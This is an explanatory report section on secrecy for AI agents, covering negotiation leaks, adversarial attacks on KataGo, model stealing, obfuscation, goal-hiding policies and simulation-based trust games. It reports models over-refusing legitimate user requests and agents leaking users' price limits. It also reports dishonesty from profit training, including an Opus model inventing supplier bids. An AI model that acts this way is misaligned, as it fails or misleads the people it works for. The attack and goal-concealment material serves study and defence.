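An agent may itself reveal its user's price limit to the other side. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models with downloadable weights on tasks such as refund disputes and private sales. Each agent's instructions included the worst terms its user would accept. The share of negotiations in which the agent stated this limit to the other side ranged from 2% for Gemma-4-26B-A4B to 80% for Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B.

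Agents often revealed their limit while trying to sound firm. In a dispute over an internet bill, a Gemma agent asked for a credit of $165 but threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides agreed "at or above $145". The company then settled at exactly $145. Agents made such disclosures only one percentage point more often when the other side tried to extract confidential information than when it was cooperative, so they seem to have volunteered most of them.

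The agents in these tests negotiated against a fixed program. Once an agent disclosed its limit, the program offered exactly that amount and did not move from it. A simple rule-based negotiator secured 70% of the available gain on average, but got none of it after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. Adding a similar sentence for two language models cut their share of the gain by about 30 percentage points. That figure covers negotiations that ended in agreement with or without the sentence and in which the model had not otherwise disclosed its limit.

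Liu notes that this program is harsher than today's language models. But a company could exploit a user's price limit even if its language model bargains poorly, by letting the model handle the conversation and using a rule like Liu's to set the price. Users can't tell beforehand whether the other side does this, so they still have good reason to keep their limits private.

The most capable commercial models may reveal less than the ones Liu tested, which had at most 120 billion weights and mostly ran without extended reasoning. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5, against a language model that pressed them for private facts. Nine mostly resisted, together leaking a private limit in 2% of conversations on the main set of tasks and 9% on a set written later.

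Three other models, including GPT-5, almost never leaked a limit, but they failed to carry out their own users' legitimate requests in most conversations. For example, an agent might refuse to summarise a seller's notes for the seller who wrote them. Li and Shi tried special instructions and several kinds of training, but none produced a model that rarely leaked limits and also rarely refused legitimate requests.

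Even an agent that never states its limit can reveal it through its behaviour. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, lists signals that include how fast the agent replies, how large its concessions are and how they change from round to round. If an agent makes smaller concessions as it nears its limit, a rival can use them to estimate the limit.

Users may not notice when their agent does badly. Anthropic's Project Deal compared stronger and weaker agents, though it did not test what happens when a price limit is exposed. In two of its four parallel markets, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65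 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer.

Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair. If people could not see that a weaker agent had cost them money, they would probably also miss losses caused by an agent leaking their price limit. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

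### Training agents for profit

Companies could also train their agents to bargain harder. Miceli-Barone's team trained Qwen3-8B to do this with two methods of reinforcement learning, GRPO and CISPO, which adjust a model to earn more of a reward. The reward was the agent's share of the possible gain.

Some buyers were trained in negotiations where only the buyer knew both price limits. On average, this training moved the price in the buyer's favour by 45% of the possible gain. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35 points, although the reward did not encourage deception. A smaller follow-up run shows how the trained buyers used the seller's limit. The table gives the seller's share of the gain in completed deals, calculated from the reported prices.

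| Buyer's agent | Seller's limit hidden | Seller's limit exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 66% | 69% |
| Trained with GRPO | 52% | 35% |
| Trained with CISPO | 57% | 28% |

The seller lost nothing by exposing its limit to the untrained buyer, but lost between 17 and 29 percentage points by exposing it to a trained buyer. Training for profit thus restored the pattern that theory predicts. Each figure comes from at most 80 negotiations with one small model, and the buyers had trained in exactly the situation shown in the last column.

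Trained sellers bargained even more aggressively but made less use of the buyer's limit. In the follow-up run, they took at least 94% of the gain in completed deals, with or without access to that limit. Sellers trained with CISPO sold above the limit on average, because the untrained buyer accepted prices that left it worse off than no deal. Hiding the limit would not have protected this buyer, which needed to refuse prices above it.

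Training with CISPO also reduced the share of these sellers' negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points when they knew the buyer's limit. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, its two copies did not learn to cooperate. With CISPO, their combined gain fell from 90% to 83% of the maximum possible when only the buyer knew both limits.

Training of this kind may also make commercial models less honest. Li and Shi quote Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which the company says that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but "less able to negotiate good deals". Opus 4.7 was also the least honest of the five models in the grocery experiment, but was no better than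 most of the others at exploiting a buyer's exposed limit.

Instructions alone can have a similar effect on newer models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids while running vending machines for a simulated year, and it ended with a record average balance of $11,182. An agent that invents competing bids could probably also exploit a real price limit if it learned one.

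## Hiding weights, goals and learning rules

An agent's policy reveals more than a single fact such as its price limit. A rival that can run the whole policy can practise against it until it finds a way to win. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

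In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacking program could give KataGo's neural network any position and see its output, but it could not read the weights. It played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

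The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A second attacker trained against the repaired program found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

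The attacker loses to human amateurs at Go. It learned KataGo's weakness with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's game records. Without a computer's help, he used it to beat a KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and he even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, a result most observers had not expected, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

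### Each repair stopped the old attack but not the next one

In December 2022 KataGo's developers added a small share of training games that started from ring positions. The original cyclic attack soon stopped working almost completely. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

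- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions.
- They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it.
- They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the flaw came from KataGo's design.

New attackers beat all three. The table shows how often the cyclic attacks won. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' own summary, *Beyond the Board*.

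| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

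The defences did make attacks more resource-intensive and less reliable. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version examined 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng's team also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But if the defender's policy is fixed, the attacker can keep training against it after the defender has stopped.

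In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and cut the cyclic attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games provided by Wang's team, so the result applies to a known attack, not to one trained against the new network.

The weakness seems to have still existed in 2026. In August, Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the program nine stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) describes the method as making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses. This was a remark, not a test, and Ke did not say which versions it applies to.

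Programs for other games can have similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with the fighting game Street Fighter in which researchers froze a trained policy and trained a new player to beat it. They tested policies from two training methods, one of which used a league of opponents, and the new player won between 91% and 96% of the time.

Some training methods produce policies that are harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker and learned with the same method as the Stratego program DeepNash. The researchers froze Solly at several stages of training and trained opponents to exploit each frozen version. The opponents did well against an early version and steadily worse against later ones, but they were fairly simple learners, and a stronger one might have found more weaknesses.

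### Published weights are not the same as a transparent policy

KataGo's developers published it in 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and analyse games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. For three years, anyone could download the weights, but neither users nor developers seem to have known that a ring of stones would defeat it.

Finding the cyclic attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics processor from 2017. A rival with less computing power would have learned little from the file. Wang's team shared its games with KataGo's developer, but a rival that found the weakness could have kept it secret and gone on winning.

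### Exploiting a predictable learning rule

Many agents change their policies with experience. A rival that knows the rule behind these changes can steer them.

A common standard for learning rules is "no regret", which means that over a long game the learner earns on average at least as much as it would have by always playing the single action that turned out best. Many such rules shift probability towards the actions that would have earned the most so far. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a rival can exploit this behaviour. The game below has the same structure as one of their examples. The exploiter chooses the row, the learner chooses the column, and the exploiter's payoff is listed first.

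| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but it can't get this by publishing a fixed policy. If it plays Down more than half the time, the learner does better with Middle than with Right. If it plays Down half the time or less, Right gives the exploiter an average of 0 at best. So the exploiter can get at most 0 from any public commitment.

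Now suppose the learner always plays the action that would have earned it the most so far, and the game lasts 200 rounds. The exploiter plays Up for the first 100 rounds and Down for the last 100.

| After round | Left would have earned | Middle would have earned | Right would have earned | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −50 | 0 | Left |
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left |
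| 120 | −10 | −80 | 0 | Right |
| 199 | −89 | −1 | 0 | Right |

From about round 111, the learner plays Right while the exploiter plays Down. The exploiter collects 2 per round for about 90 rounds, or roughly 180 in total. Middle is the learner's best response throughout, but the learner avoids it because of its poor record in the first half.

The learner earns about 0 in total. No single action played in all 200 rounds would have earned more, so the learner has no regret by the usual standard. But it would have earned about 90 more if it had played Middle in the rounds where it played Right.

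No-swap-regret learning rules guard against this second kind of mistake. Over a long game, a learner using such a rule could not have gained much on average by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that a rival who knows the rule can earn essentially no more per round than it could by publishing its own best fixed policy. An agent that uses a no-swap-regret rule therefore has much less reason to hide it, just as the rock-paper-scissors robot has no reason to hide its probabilities.

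An agent with a weaker learning rule could hide the rule or its own payoffs. The exploiter in the example needs to know both to work out when the learner will switch.

### Shaping what a rival learns

Opponent shaping means choosing actions partly for their effect on what a rival learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*.

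Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if its rival will stay the same. A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ₁ to raise:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

The term η∇₂V₂ is the rival's next policy update, where ∇₂V₂ is the direction that raises the rival's payoff fastest and η is the step size. The LOLA learner chooses its policy based on the payoff it will get after that update.

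In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually end up defecting. Two LOLA learners often learn to cooperate, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection because each anticipates that this will teach the other to cooperate. Knowing a rival's learning rule can therefore help both sides.

An agent can also learn to extort a rival that is still learning. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by having it play against a rival throughout the rival's training, then repeat the process with a fresh copy. This let the agent learn which early behaviour leads to high payoffs later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to make ordinary learners cooperate while it took most of the gain.

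An agent that can practise against a rival can learn how the rival responds without seeing its learning rule. Hiding the rule therefore gives little protection to an agent if anyone can obtain fresh, untrained copies of it. For example, if a company sells a shopping agent that adapts to each seller, a seller could buy copies and practise on them.

### Keeping the weights from a rival

The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the owner's servers and let others deal with the agent only through messages. A rival then can't read the weights or run unlimited private tests, and the owner can limit how many questions the agent answers.

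A model's answers can still reveal some of its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent ordinary queries to two older OpenAI models and recovered each model's entire last layer for less than $20. The rest of the weights stayed hidden, and OpenAI changed its service to make the attack harder.

A rival may not need an agent's weights to exploit it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker program that uses its past hands against an opponent to adapt to that opponent's mistakes. It was trained on the assumption that weak opponents keep the same policy, so an agent that changes its play would be harder to exploit this way. A rival can also practise on a similar agent. Wang's attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Human players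 did much better with the same idea and beat several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

Withholding weights also rules out some cooperation. A rival that can't inspect an agent's program can't check that the agent will keep a conditional promise, so the two can't make the kind of agreement that Tennenholtz's programs reach by reading each other's code.

#### Protected hardware

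Sometimes an agent has to run on someone else's computer, such as a marketplace's server. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted so that the computer's owner can't read the agent's weights or prompt. They can also issue a signed statement of which program is running, so an agent can prove it is running an approved program without revealing its weights.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* that confidential computing slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The bigger drawback is having to trust the chip and its maker. In 2025 researchers used an attack called *TEE.fail* to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a rival has if it owns the server. The stolen keys also let an attacker forge the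 signed statements.

Protected hardware does not hide an agent's behaviour. The other side still sees every message and offer the agent sends, and can learn from them just as it could if the agent ran on a distant server.

#### Encryption

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of the weights and inputs that looks meaningless by itself, and they calculate the answer together. No computer learns the weights unless enough of them combine their shares.

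Both methods are slow. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran a language model with seven billion weights across three computers and took about five minutes to produce one token. At that speed, a 50-token counteroffer would take more than four hours. Encryption is more practical for small calculations, such as checking whether a buyer's limit is above a seller's, though whoever receives the result can still infer something about the private inputs.

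#### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before but nobody can understand the code. If this worked perfectly, an agent could give its program to a rival, and the rival would learn only what it could find out by running the program.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. The idea behind their proof is a program that contains a secret and a long random password, and does two things:

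- If someone enters the password, it outputs a particular code word.
- If someone enters another program, it gives that program the password. If the other program answers with the right code word, it reveals the secret.

Someone who can only send inputs to the program has almost no chance of guessing the password or of writing a program that outputs the code word. But someone who has any working version of the code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input. The program then runs that copy on the password, gets the code word back and outputs the secret.

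The proof shows that some programs can't be hidden, but it doesn't rule out hiding others. Researchers have since turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2021) shows how to achieve this under widely studied cryptographic assumptions. Known constructions are far too slow for anything as large as a language model.

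Even a perfect obfuscator would not protect a buyer's price limit. Suppose a buyer's agent accepts any price up to a limit, set in whole dollars from $1 to $1,023. A seller with a scrambled copy of the agent can offer it $512, restart it, and then offer $256 or $768 depending on the answer. Each test roughly halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find the exact limit. The real agent might walk away after the third offer, but the seller can restart the copy after each test so that it has no memory of earlier offers.

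### Policies trained to hide a goal

Protecting the weights doesn't stop an agent's actions from revealing what it wants. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents to take this into account. An agent that wants to hide its goal maximises:

E[reward] − β I(A; G | S)

Here I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its goal G in situation S. It measures how much an observer who knows the policy and the situation learns about the goal by seeing the action. β sets how much reward the agent will give up to reveal less. If β has a plus sign in front of it, the agent tries to make its goal obvious, which helps a partner. In two simple games, agents trained to hide their goals reduced a competing agent's reward, even though they had never trained against it.

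A small example shows the cost. An agent needs one of two rare parts, each with equal probability, and a rival will watch which supplier it contacts. The agent earns 1 if it contacts the right supplier and 0 otherwise. If it contacts the right one with probability q, its expected reward is q, and its action reveals 1 − H(q) bits about the goal, where:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Setting the derivative of q − β(1 − H(q)) to zero gives q/(1 − q) = 2^(1/β).

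| β | Expected reward | Information revealed, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The first 20% of the reward buys most of the concealment. After that, the agent pays more and more to hide what little remains.

Shi, Bu and Fu (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes*, instead fix the least reward the agent will accept and hide as much as possible within that limit. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves between states, and each move's result depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Their agent solves this problem:

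maximise H(Z | Y) subject to V ≥ δ

Z is 1 if the agent finishes in one of a set of secret locations and 0 if it doesn't. Y is everything the observer sees, V is the agent's expected total reward and δ is the minimum reward it will accept. H(Z | Y) measures how uncertain the observer is about Z after seeing Y, from 0 bits if the observer is sure to 1 bit if both values seem equally likely. The observer knows the agent's policy exactly, so the agent has to hide its location through its choice of route.

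In the researchers' experiment, a robot moved around a six-by-six grid for ten steps and received a reward of 0.1 each time it reached a goal. Four sensors covered parts of the grid, and each missed the robot 10% of the time. The robot had to earn an average total reward of at least 0.3. It learned a policy that earned 0.328 and left the observer with 0.93 bits of uncertainty, about the same as between two outcomes with 65% and 35% chances.

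The robot earned less reward this way, because it kept crossing between sensor areas to confuse the observer when it could have stayed at a goal. Acting more randomly would not have been a good substitute. The researchers compared their method with a standard one that rewards an agent for varying its actions. The standard method never left the observer with more than 0.4 bits of uncertainty, and when they increased the randomness, the robot's reward fell below 0.3.

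Hiding where the robot had started was much harder. The robot began in one of four corners with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, but the best policy found preserved only 0.33 bits because the sensors detected too much of the robot's first moves.

An opponent can also force an agent to reveal its goal. *Synthesis of Opacity-Enforcing Winning Strategies Against Colluded Opponent* (Shi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a robot tries to complete a secret task while an opponent tries to stop it. If the opponent can't stop the robot, it tries to make the robot's success obvious to a third party with a limited view. The paper gives a method for finding a strategy that completes the task and keeps it secret whatever the opponent does. If no such strategy exists, the robot can complete the task only by giving away its secret, and randomising doesn't help.

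### When secrecy hurts the agent that keeps it

An agent that hides its policy may also lose the ability to predict how others will respond to it. Suppose a bank's lending agent wants to approve applicants whose true credit score is at least 600. Applicants can raise their score by up to 50 points without becoming any more likely to repay, for example by opening extra credit cards. The bank expects this, so it sets the pass mark at 650.

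If the bank publishes the pass mark, everyone with a true score of 600 or more reaches 650 and nobody below 600 can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

If the bank keeps the pass mark secret, applicants have to guess it. Suppose they all think it is 640 when it is actually 650. Applicants with true scores from 600 to 640 raise their scores only to 640. Those between 640 and 650 think they have already passed and do nothing. A guess that is ten points too low therefore leads the bank to reject everyone in a fifty-point range, from 600 to 650, all of whom it wanted to approve.

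Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra mistakes the price of opacity. Let f be the bank's rule and g the applicants' estimate of it. Then:

price of opacity = err(f, g) − err(f, f)

The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their estimate of its rule, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the first is larger, the bank would do better to publish the rule.

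Secrecy is certain to raise the bank's error rate if the share of applicants whose decisions it changes, E, is more than twice err(f, f), the bank's error rate under openness. Some of these changes turn right decisions into wrong ones, and the rest turn wrong decisions into right ones. The share of applicants whose decisions are corrected can't be larger than err(f, f), because the bank would have misjudged all of them under openness. The share who are newly misjudged is therefore at least E − err(f, f), so the error rate rises by at least E − 2err(f, f).

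The researchers tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using a rule designed to withstand gaming. Simulated applicants estimated the secret rule from examples of earlier decisions. When they had only a few examples, secrecy added about 9 percentage points to the error rate. With 4,096 examples each, it still added about 4. Secrecy did the most harm to applicants who knew few other borrowers, since they had fewer examples to learn from. When applicants had the fewest examples, the secret rule rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved.

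Secrecy can still help if the rule makes no allowance for gaming. If the bank had set its pass mark at 600 and published it, everyone with a true score from 550 to 600 would have passed by gaming their scores. With a secret mark, it would have made no mistakes if applicants had left their scores alone. The price of opacity can also be negative for a robust rule, when applicants' wrong guesses happen to cancel the rule's errors. The bank can't count on either result, because outsiders try to uncover secret rules. In Germany, volunteers collected people's credit data to reconstruct the scoring method of the credit agency Schufa.

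### When an agent should reveal its draw

An agent that judges others may even gain by revealing its random choices. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) compare two ways of using a randomised rule. Applicants either know the probabilities but must act before the draw, or see the drawn rule before acting.

Suppose an online marketplace admits traders according to their profile, which is either general or one of ten specialist types. Traders can switch from the general profile to any specialist one, but from a specialist profile only to the general one. The marketplace has ten possible rules, each admitting a single specialist profile, and it picks one at random. An adversary who knows the probability of each rule, but not which one was picked, chooses who applies.

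If traders must act before the draw, the adversary can make the marketplace wrong at least half the time:

- If the general profile gets in with probability 50% or more, the adversary sends a bad trader with a specialist profile, who can switch to the general one.
- If some specialist profile gets in with probability 50% or more, the adversary sends a bad trader who already has it.
- If every profile gets in less than half the time, the adversary sends a good trader with the general profile, who will probably be rejected wherever they go.

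Now suppose the marketplace draws one of its ten rules with equal probability and announces it before traders choose their profiles. A good trader with the general profile switches to the profile that the rule admits and always gets in. A bad trader with a specialist profile gets in only if the rule drawn favours that profile, which has a 10% chance of happening. The marketplace is now wrong at most 10% of the time against these traders.

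Ahmadi and colleagues prove more generally that when applicants see the draw, the marketplace can learn from experience so that its average error rate approaches that of the best fixed rule. When applicants see only the probabilities, in some cases it can't, however long it learns. In rock-paper-scissors, revealing the draw makes the robot lose because its opponent wants it to. Here, revealing the draw helps because it shows good traders how to get in, which the marketplace also wants.

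The draw must still stay secret until the adversary has chosen who applies. If the adversary saw the draw first, it could send a bad trader with the winning profile every time, and the marketplace would always be wrong.

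## When one agent can pay to simulate another

The protections in the previous section make it harder for a rival to run a copy of an agent. But an owner may want a rival to do so, because a rival that can check what the agent will do may be willing to trust it. In 2023, Kovařík and colleagues modelled this as a game in which one player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost to learn exactly which action the other will take, even if that action is chosen at random, and then play a best response. The other player can't tell whether the simulator has paid.

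### A trust game

A saver has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company offers an AI agent that would use the money to make a $50,000 profit, which the saver and the company would split. But the company may have told the agent to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the saver's first.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent betrays |
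|---|---|---|
| **Saver trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Saver walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the company would earn 150 by betraying a trusting saver and 25 by cooperating. The saver expects betrayal and declines the deal, so both get 0.

Now suppose the company shares enough of the agent's code that the saver can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If the simulated agent cooperates, the saver trusts the real one. Otherwise, the saver walks away.

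Both sides have to randomise, because neither constant cooperation nor constant checking is stable. If the agent always cooperated, the saver would learn nothing from checking and could save the $7,000 by trusting blindly, but the company would then do better to betray. If the saver always checked, the company would never betray, and the checks would be a waste of money.

Let d be the probability that the agent betrays. The saver's average payoff is:

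- 25(1 − d) − 100d from trusting blindly
- 25(1 − d) − 7 from checking first

The saver is indifferent between checking and not checking when 100d = 7, where d is the probability that the agent betrays, so the agent betrays 7% of the time. The company earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not the saver checks. It earns 150 by betraying if the saver doesn't check, and nothing if the saver does. If the saver checks with probability s, the company is indifferent when 150(1 − s) = 25, which gives s = 5/6.

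In this equilibrium the saver averages 16.25 and the company 25, compared with 0 each without simulation. The deal could have created 50 in total, so 8.75 is lost. About 5.8 of that is spent on the programmer, and the other 2.9 is lost when a check reveals a betrayal and the saver walks away.

Kovařík and colleagues measure what the simulator gains from a check by the value of information:

VoI(π₂) = Σ_b π₂(b) max_a u₁(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π₂(b) u₁(a, b)

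Here π₂(b) is the probability that the simulated player takes action b, and u₁(a, b) is the simulator's payoff from responding with action a. The first term is the simulator's average payoff if it sees each action before responding. The second is its highest average payoff if it knows only the probabilities. Whenever the simulator randomises between simulating and not simulating, the difference between the two terms must equal the cost of simulation. In the trust game, this difference is 23.25 − 16.25 = 7.

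The saver therefore gains nothing on average from running a check, but being able to run one helps it because the threat of a check reduces betrayal to 7%.

### What a lower cost changes

The same calculation works for other costs.

| Cost of simulation | Agent betrays | Saver checks | Saver averages | Company averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
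| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | No deal | Never | 0 | 0 |

How often the saver checks depends only on how tempting betrayal is for the company, so the saver doesn't check more often when checking gets cheaper. If a successful theft earned the company 50 instead of 150, the saver would check half the time. How often the agent betrays depends on the saver's cost of checking and possible loss. If the saver stood to lose 200 instead of 100, the agent would betray 3.5% of the time.

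Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in any game. Each game has a finite number of threshold costs. Between two neighbouring thresholds, the simulator's policy can stay the same while the other player's probabilities change linearly with the cost.

But cheap simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the agent betrays at least 72% of the time, a check isn't worth $7,000, and the saver walks away without checking. The company then has no reason to improve the agent, because nobody is checking it. This is also an equilibrium, and both sides get 0.

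### Where simulation helps and where it does harm

The trust game belongs to a wider class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, if the simulated player could publicly commit to one action before the other player responds, the best such commitment would always leave both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the trust game, committing to cooperate gives each side 25 instead of 0.

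In every generalised trust game, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any equilibrium without it. (The theorem also assumes that if the simulator has several equally good responses, the other player is indifferent between them.)

The proof starts from the other player's best commitment and the simulator's best response to it. Both players prefer this pair to every Nash equilibrium of the original game, so it can't be one itself. The simulator is already best-responding, so the other player must be the one who gains by deviating. In the equilibrium with simulation, that player deviates with a probability proportional to the cost of simulation, and the simulator simulates just often enough to cancel the gain. As the cost approaches zero, so does the probability of deviating, and both players get almost what the commitment would have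 given them.

In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 from the picker if right and pays the picker 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the picker gains 0.8 on average. If simulation costs less than 1.8, the guesser simulates every time and always guesses correctly, so the picker loses 1.

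Simulation can also hurt both players. In the joint-project game, two partners can start a business that would earn each 100. One partner puts the profits in a savings account with a four-letter password. The other, who may be able to simulate the first, can leave the account alone or make one guess at the password.

| | Simulator | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 0 |
| Project, no guess | 100 | 100 |
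| Project, correct guess | 200 | −10 |
| Project, wrong guess | −999 | 123 |

There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess leads to jail. Without simulation, nobody guesses, so the project goes ahead and each partner gets 100.

Now suppose the simulator can pay 2 to learn the password. It would then steal the profits and end up with 198. The partner can therefore accept the project only 2% of the time, because if it accepted more often, the simulator would pay for the password every time. On average, the simulator gets 2 and the partner gets 0, although they could have had 100 each.

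In the trust game, simulation protects the saver from betrayal by the company. In the joint project, the password-holder couldn't cheat anyway, and simulation lets the other partner steal.

### When only the policy can be read

In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues studied simulation that reveals an agent's probabilities but not the action it will draw, as with the rock-paper-scissors robot. Hiding the drawn action can remove the benefit of simulation entirely.

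In their example, a robot asks for a $100,000 loan on its owner's behalf. The lender can simulate the robot for $2,000. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars, with the lender's first. The middle row can be ignored for now.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Walk away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the robot always cooperates. If its owner lowered the cooperation rate to 99%, a lender who read this policy would still lend, because the loan would earn the lender 18.8 on average. The owner would gain a little, so it has a reason to lower the rate further. At 85%, the lender earns an average of 2 from the loan, which just covers the cost of the simulation.

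The owner can lower the robot's cooperation rate further, because the lender has already spent the 2 on simulation by the time it reads the policy and will lend as long as the loan itself has a positive average return. That return reaches zero when the robot cooperates with probability 100/120, or 83.3%. The owner therefore lowers the rate to that point, where the lender breaks even on the loan on average and loses the 2 it spent on simulation. A lender who foresees this won't simulate. The owner then has no reason to send a cooperative robot, so the lender doesn't lend.

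If simulation revealed the draw, the owner couldn't do this. Whenever the lender checked, it could refuse if the robot was going to betray, so the betrayal would earn the owner nothing. If simulation cost 2, the lender would average 17.6 and the owner 20, by the same calculation as in the saver's game.

The 2024 paper proves more generally that, in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, reading only the policy can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The proof assumes that the simulated player never picks a response if another would be better for both. The simulated player can make one of the simulator's choices barely acceptable and respond as harshly as possible to all the others. The simulator then gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself, so it won't pay to simulate. The result covers the basic loan game, because the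 robot's action matters only if the lender has trusted it.

### Partial trust can restore the benefit

Suppose the lender can also choose partial trust, for example by secretly registering the business in a country with higher taxes and safer banks. This halves the profit but limits what the robot can steal.

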